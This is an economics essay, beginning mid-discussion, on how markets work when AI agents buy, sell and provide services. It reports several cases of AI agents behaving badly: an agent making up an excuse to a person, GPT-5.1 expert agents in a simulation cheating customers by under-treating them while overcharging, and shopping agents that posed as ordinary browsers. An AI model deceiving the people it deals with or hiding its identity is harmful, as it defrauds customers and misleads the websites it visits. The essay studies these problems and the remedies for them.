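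Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two averages cover different items. The $2.45 figure is the better estimate of what a weak agent costs a buyer.

The owners of weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their results with Opus. With so few people, that is not statistically distinguishable from chance (at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus), and the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%. These participants saw the results of all four versions side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one and have even less chance of spotting a poor agent.

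Here people didn't know how good their own agents were, so the lemons problem is in the market for hiring an agent. Suppose the stronger agent gains its owner $14 more than the weaker one and costs $10 more to run. It is worth hiring, but customers who can't tell the two apart and think each equally likely will pay only $7 extra, so nobody can profitably supply it. Customers who can choose a model by name avoid this problem. Those who hire an agent under another brand may not know which model it runs on, or whether the company has switched to a cheaper one.

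Tougher instructions didn't make up for a weak model either. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they paid when buying or on how much of their asking price they got when selling.

AI agents can say false things even when everyone knows they are AI. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody lost anything as a result, but a made-up detail about a bike's condition would have mattered to a buyer.

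The experiment was a friendly test among volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. It also prevented the congestion that Shahidi and colleagues expect, because agents in the Slack channel were picked at random to take a turn. In an open market, if 69 agents each asked about all of the roughly 500 items, they would send over 34,000 messages to make fewer than 200 deals. A fee of one cent per message would cost each agent about $5, giving its owner a reason to be choosier.

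### What buyers do with better information

If customers can't judge an AI system by using it, a regulator could require its maker to publish test results. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *When Life Gives You AI*. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad systems, or lemons, were right 15% of the time.

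Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and nobody was told how many. Some people saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was an imperfect guide because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. Another group of 30 people faced nine lemons and also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

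The table shows how often a decision would be right on average, given those rates. Judging by earlier studies, people deciding for themselves would be right about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among the ten systems | System picked at random | System picked from those with high scores | System picked with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

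With three lemons, people should have used the AI systems whether or not they saw scores. With six lemons, they should have used them only if they saw the scores, and with nine, they should have used them only if they had full information.

People used AI less when there were more lemons, but they didn't adjust enough. In the names-only and scores groups combined, people handed over about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. Their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been right.

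Accuracy scores didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. When the market had three low-quality systems, or lemons, people who saw scores got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten than people who saw only names. With six lemons, they got about 0.8 more right, and with nine there was no clear gain. A partial label such as an accuracy score can therefore help a lot when most systems are good, but much less when most are lemons.

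Full information had the largest effect, leading people to make about three more right decisions in ten. But they still handed over only 58% of their decisions, though almost everyone would have done better to hand over all of them. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, though the experiment can't separate these reasons. So even if buyers could see exactly how good each agent was, good agents might get less work than their quality justifies.

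The lemons in this experiment were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is much worse than guessing. Lemons in real markets are likely to be closer in quality to the good systems, so they would harm buyers less but be harder to recognise. The experiment also fixed prices and kept the systems from leaving, so it tested how buyers respond to lemons but not whether good sellers withdraw.

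### When the buyer can't tell what was needed

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed only a minor repair. Economists call services like this credence goods, because the expert who sells the repair also decides which repair is needed.

Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides. Four expert agents competed for four customer agents, each of whom had a big problem or a small one with equal probability. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the customer. A big repair cost the expert 6 and fixed either problem, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only small problems. A customer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

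The most profitable way to cheat was to do the small repair every time and charge for the big one. The small repair solves the problem half the time, so the customer's average payoff is 5 minus the price, and the customer should stay away if the price is above 3.4. Expert agents with no particular objective asked for about 8 and planned to cheat every time. The customer agents all stayed away, so there was no trade.

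When a liability rule forced experts to solve whatever problem the customer had, all the customers came back and every problem was solved. The experts still charged about 8, even for small repairs, but customers now got 2 on average, slightly more than they got by staying away.

When the same agents met for 16 rounds without a liability rule, competition pushed prices down and almost all customers were buying by the fourth round, but most experts kept cheating. The customer agents paid attention to how low a price was and largely ignored whether it gave the expert a reason to cheat.

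Letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before helped or hurt them depending on the experts' instructions. When the experts were told to maximise their own earnings, the four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise experts and $160 if they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market throughout. When the experts had no stated objective, recognition raised the customers' earnings from $103 to $184. Each customer saw only its own history, though, so these results don't show how well public reviews would work.

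The experts' instructions mattered more than reputation did. The same model that cheated almost every time mostly stopped under-treating customers when a sentence in its instructions told it to care only about fairness, or about both sides' combined earnings. A customer can't see those instructions, so knowing that the other party is an AI, or even which model it runs on, doesn't show whether it will cheat. Because the principal writes the instructions, customers have good reason to want to know who the principal is.

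### Naming an agent and its principal

Web browsers normally identify themselves with a user-agent string, a short piece of text they send when requesting a page. A developer can give an AI agent the same string as an ordinary browser.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a method for signing web requests. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

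A signature shows only that the sender of a request holds a particular key. To learn which company holds the key, a website needs a registry that matches keys to companies whose identity somebody has checked. That company is often not the principal. If a customer uses ChatGPT to hire a freelancer, the freelancer needs to know that the customer has agreed to pay. The customer could sign a separate statement saying, for example, that the agent may spend up to $50. If the principal wants to stay anonymous, a credential could show that a verified person vouches for the agent.

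Signatures help honest agents more than they expose dishonest ones. Suppose 900 people visit a website, along with 50 agents that sign their requests and 50 that pose as people. Only about 5% of the 950 visitors without a signature are agents. If the site assumed the worst about visitors who don't sign, as buyers do about sellers who don't disclose in the full-disclosure result, it would turn away 900 people.

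Hidden agents can also harm websites they never visit. If an advertiser values a person's visit at 10 cents and an agent's at nothing, and thinks that 30% of visits come from agents, it will pay 7 cents a visit. A site with only human readers also gets 7 cents, unless it can prove that its readers are people. Signatures would let advertisers exclude agents that identify themselves, but advertisers would still pay less per visit to account for the hidden ones.

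### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Companies have little reason to identify their agents if websites respond by blocking them. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been fighting over this in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop for a customer. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it identify its agents. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of customers' accounts.

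Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts during the case, but an appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it in August. Smith (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The federal law punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using Comet's agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken the law. It also thought that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges.

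In August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide. It concerns only a temporary order, and Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions on other grounds, such as causing harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, on September 21, that relies on contract law instead.

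Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, the previous evening. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the assistant couldn't see people's passwords. Amazon says shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

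A shop can reasonably want to know when software is using its customers' accounts. But Amazon sells AI agents too, so it may gain from shutting out rival agents, even good ones. Its evidence of harm was thin. It argued that Comet's agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court called this sort of harm abstract, especially since customers had chosen to use the agent.

Amazon already knew who the agent's principal was, because the agent shopped through a customer's account with that customer's payment details. Amazon could collect payment or close the account, whatever software the customer used. A client on the job board who knows only that a freelancer is an AI has no such protection.

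### Guarantees, escrow, deposits and reputation

A client can know who the principal is without knowing how good the work will be. The older remedies for hidden quality can help, and some of them work even when the principal is anonymous.

| Remedy | What happens if the work is poor | Does the client need to know the principal? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The principal refunds the client | Yes | The principal may refuse or disappear |
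| Escrow | A third party returns the fee, which it has held since the start | No | It covers only the fee |
| Deposit | The principal loses money put down in advance | No | One deposit may cover too many jobs |
| Reputation | The principal loses future work | A permanent name is enough | The principal can switch to a worse agent |

The guarantee described earlier refunds $80 of a $100 fee for poor work. An agent that fails on one job in 20 therefore costs its principal an average of $4 a job in refunds, while one that always fails costs $80. If the principal switches to a cheaper model that fails on three jobs in ten, refunds rise to an average of $24 a job, so the principal bears the cost of the switch even if no client notices that the model has changed.

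Escrow gives the client the same protection against a principal who might vanish, because a third party already has the money. It does not cover damage beyond the fee. In one of the North Korean cases described earlier, the employers' other costs came to about twice the wages, so holding back the wages would not have covered them.

A deposit can be larger than the fee. Mehta and colleagues found that deposits limited deception in their experimental market, but a fixed deposit is less effective against software, which can take on many more jobs at once than most human sellers. A principal who deposits $500 and then sells 50 pieces of $20 work for $100 each gains $4,000 and loses only the deposit. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of unfinished jobs. If the site catches half of the poor work, the deposit must exceed $160 per job, or $8,000 for 50 jobs. Tying up that much for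 a week costs only about $15 at an interest rate of 10% a year, but a newcomer may not have $8,000.

A reputation system requires no money up front. If all of a principal's agents share one record, poor work by any of them loses business for the others, and the principal can't escape the record by opening another account. But the record describes past work, and the principal may since have replaced the model that did it. Few individual customers would notice if the new model did worse work, judging by the Anthropic experiment, which needed 782 deals across its four versions to measure price differences of two or three dollars. A large marketplace handles far more deals than that, so it could detect a decline that its customers can't, and publish each principal's recent results.

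All four remedies depend on somebody recognising poor work, which an expert's customers can't do. They could instead pay one agent a flat fee to diagnose the problem and hire another, from a different principal, to fix it. The first agent's principal would gain nothing by recommending a bigger repair than necessary. Two diagnoses would be safer than one, and agents may make a second opinion cheap. But two agents running on the same model could easily make the same mistake.
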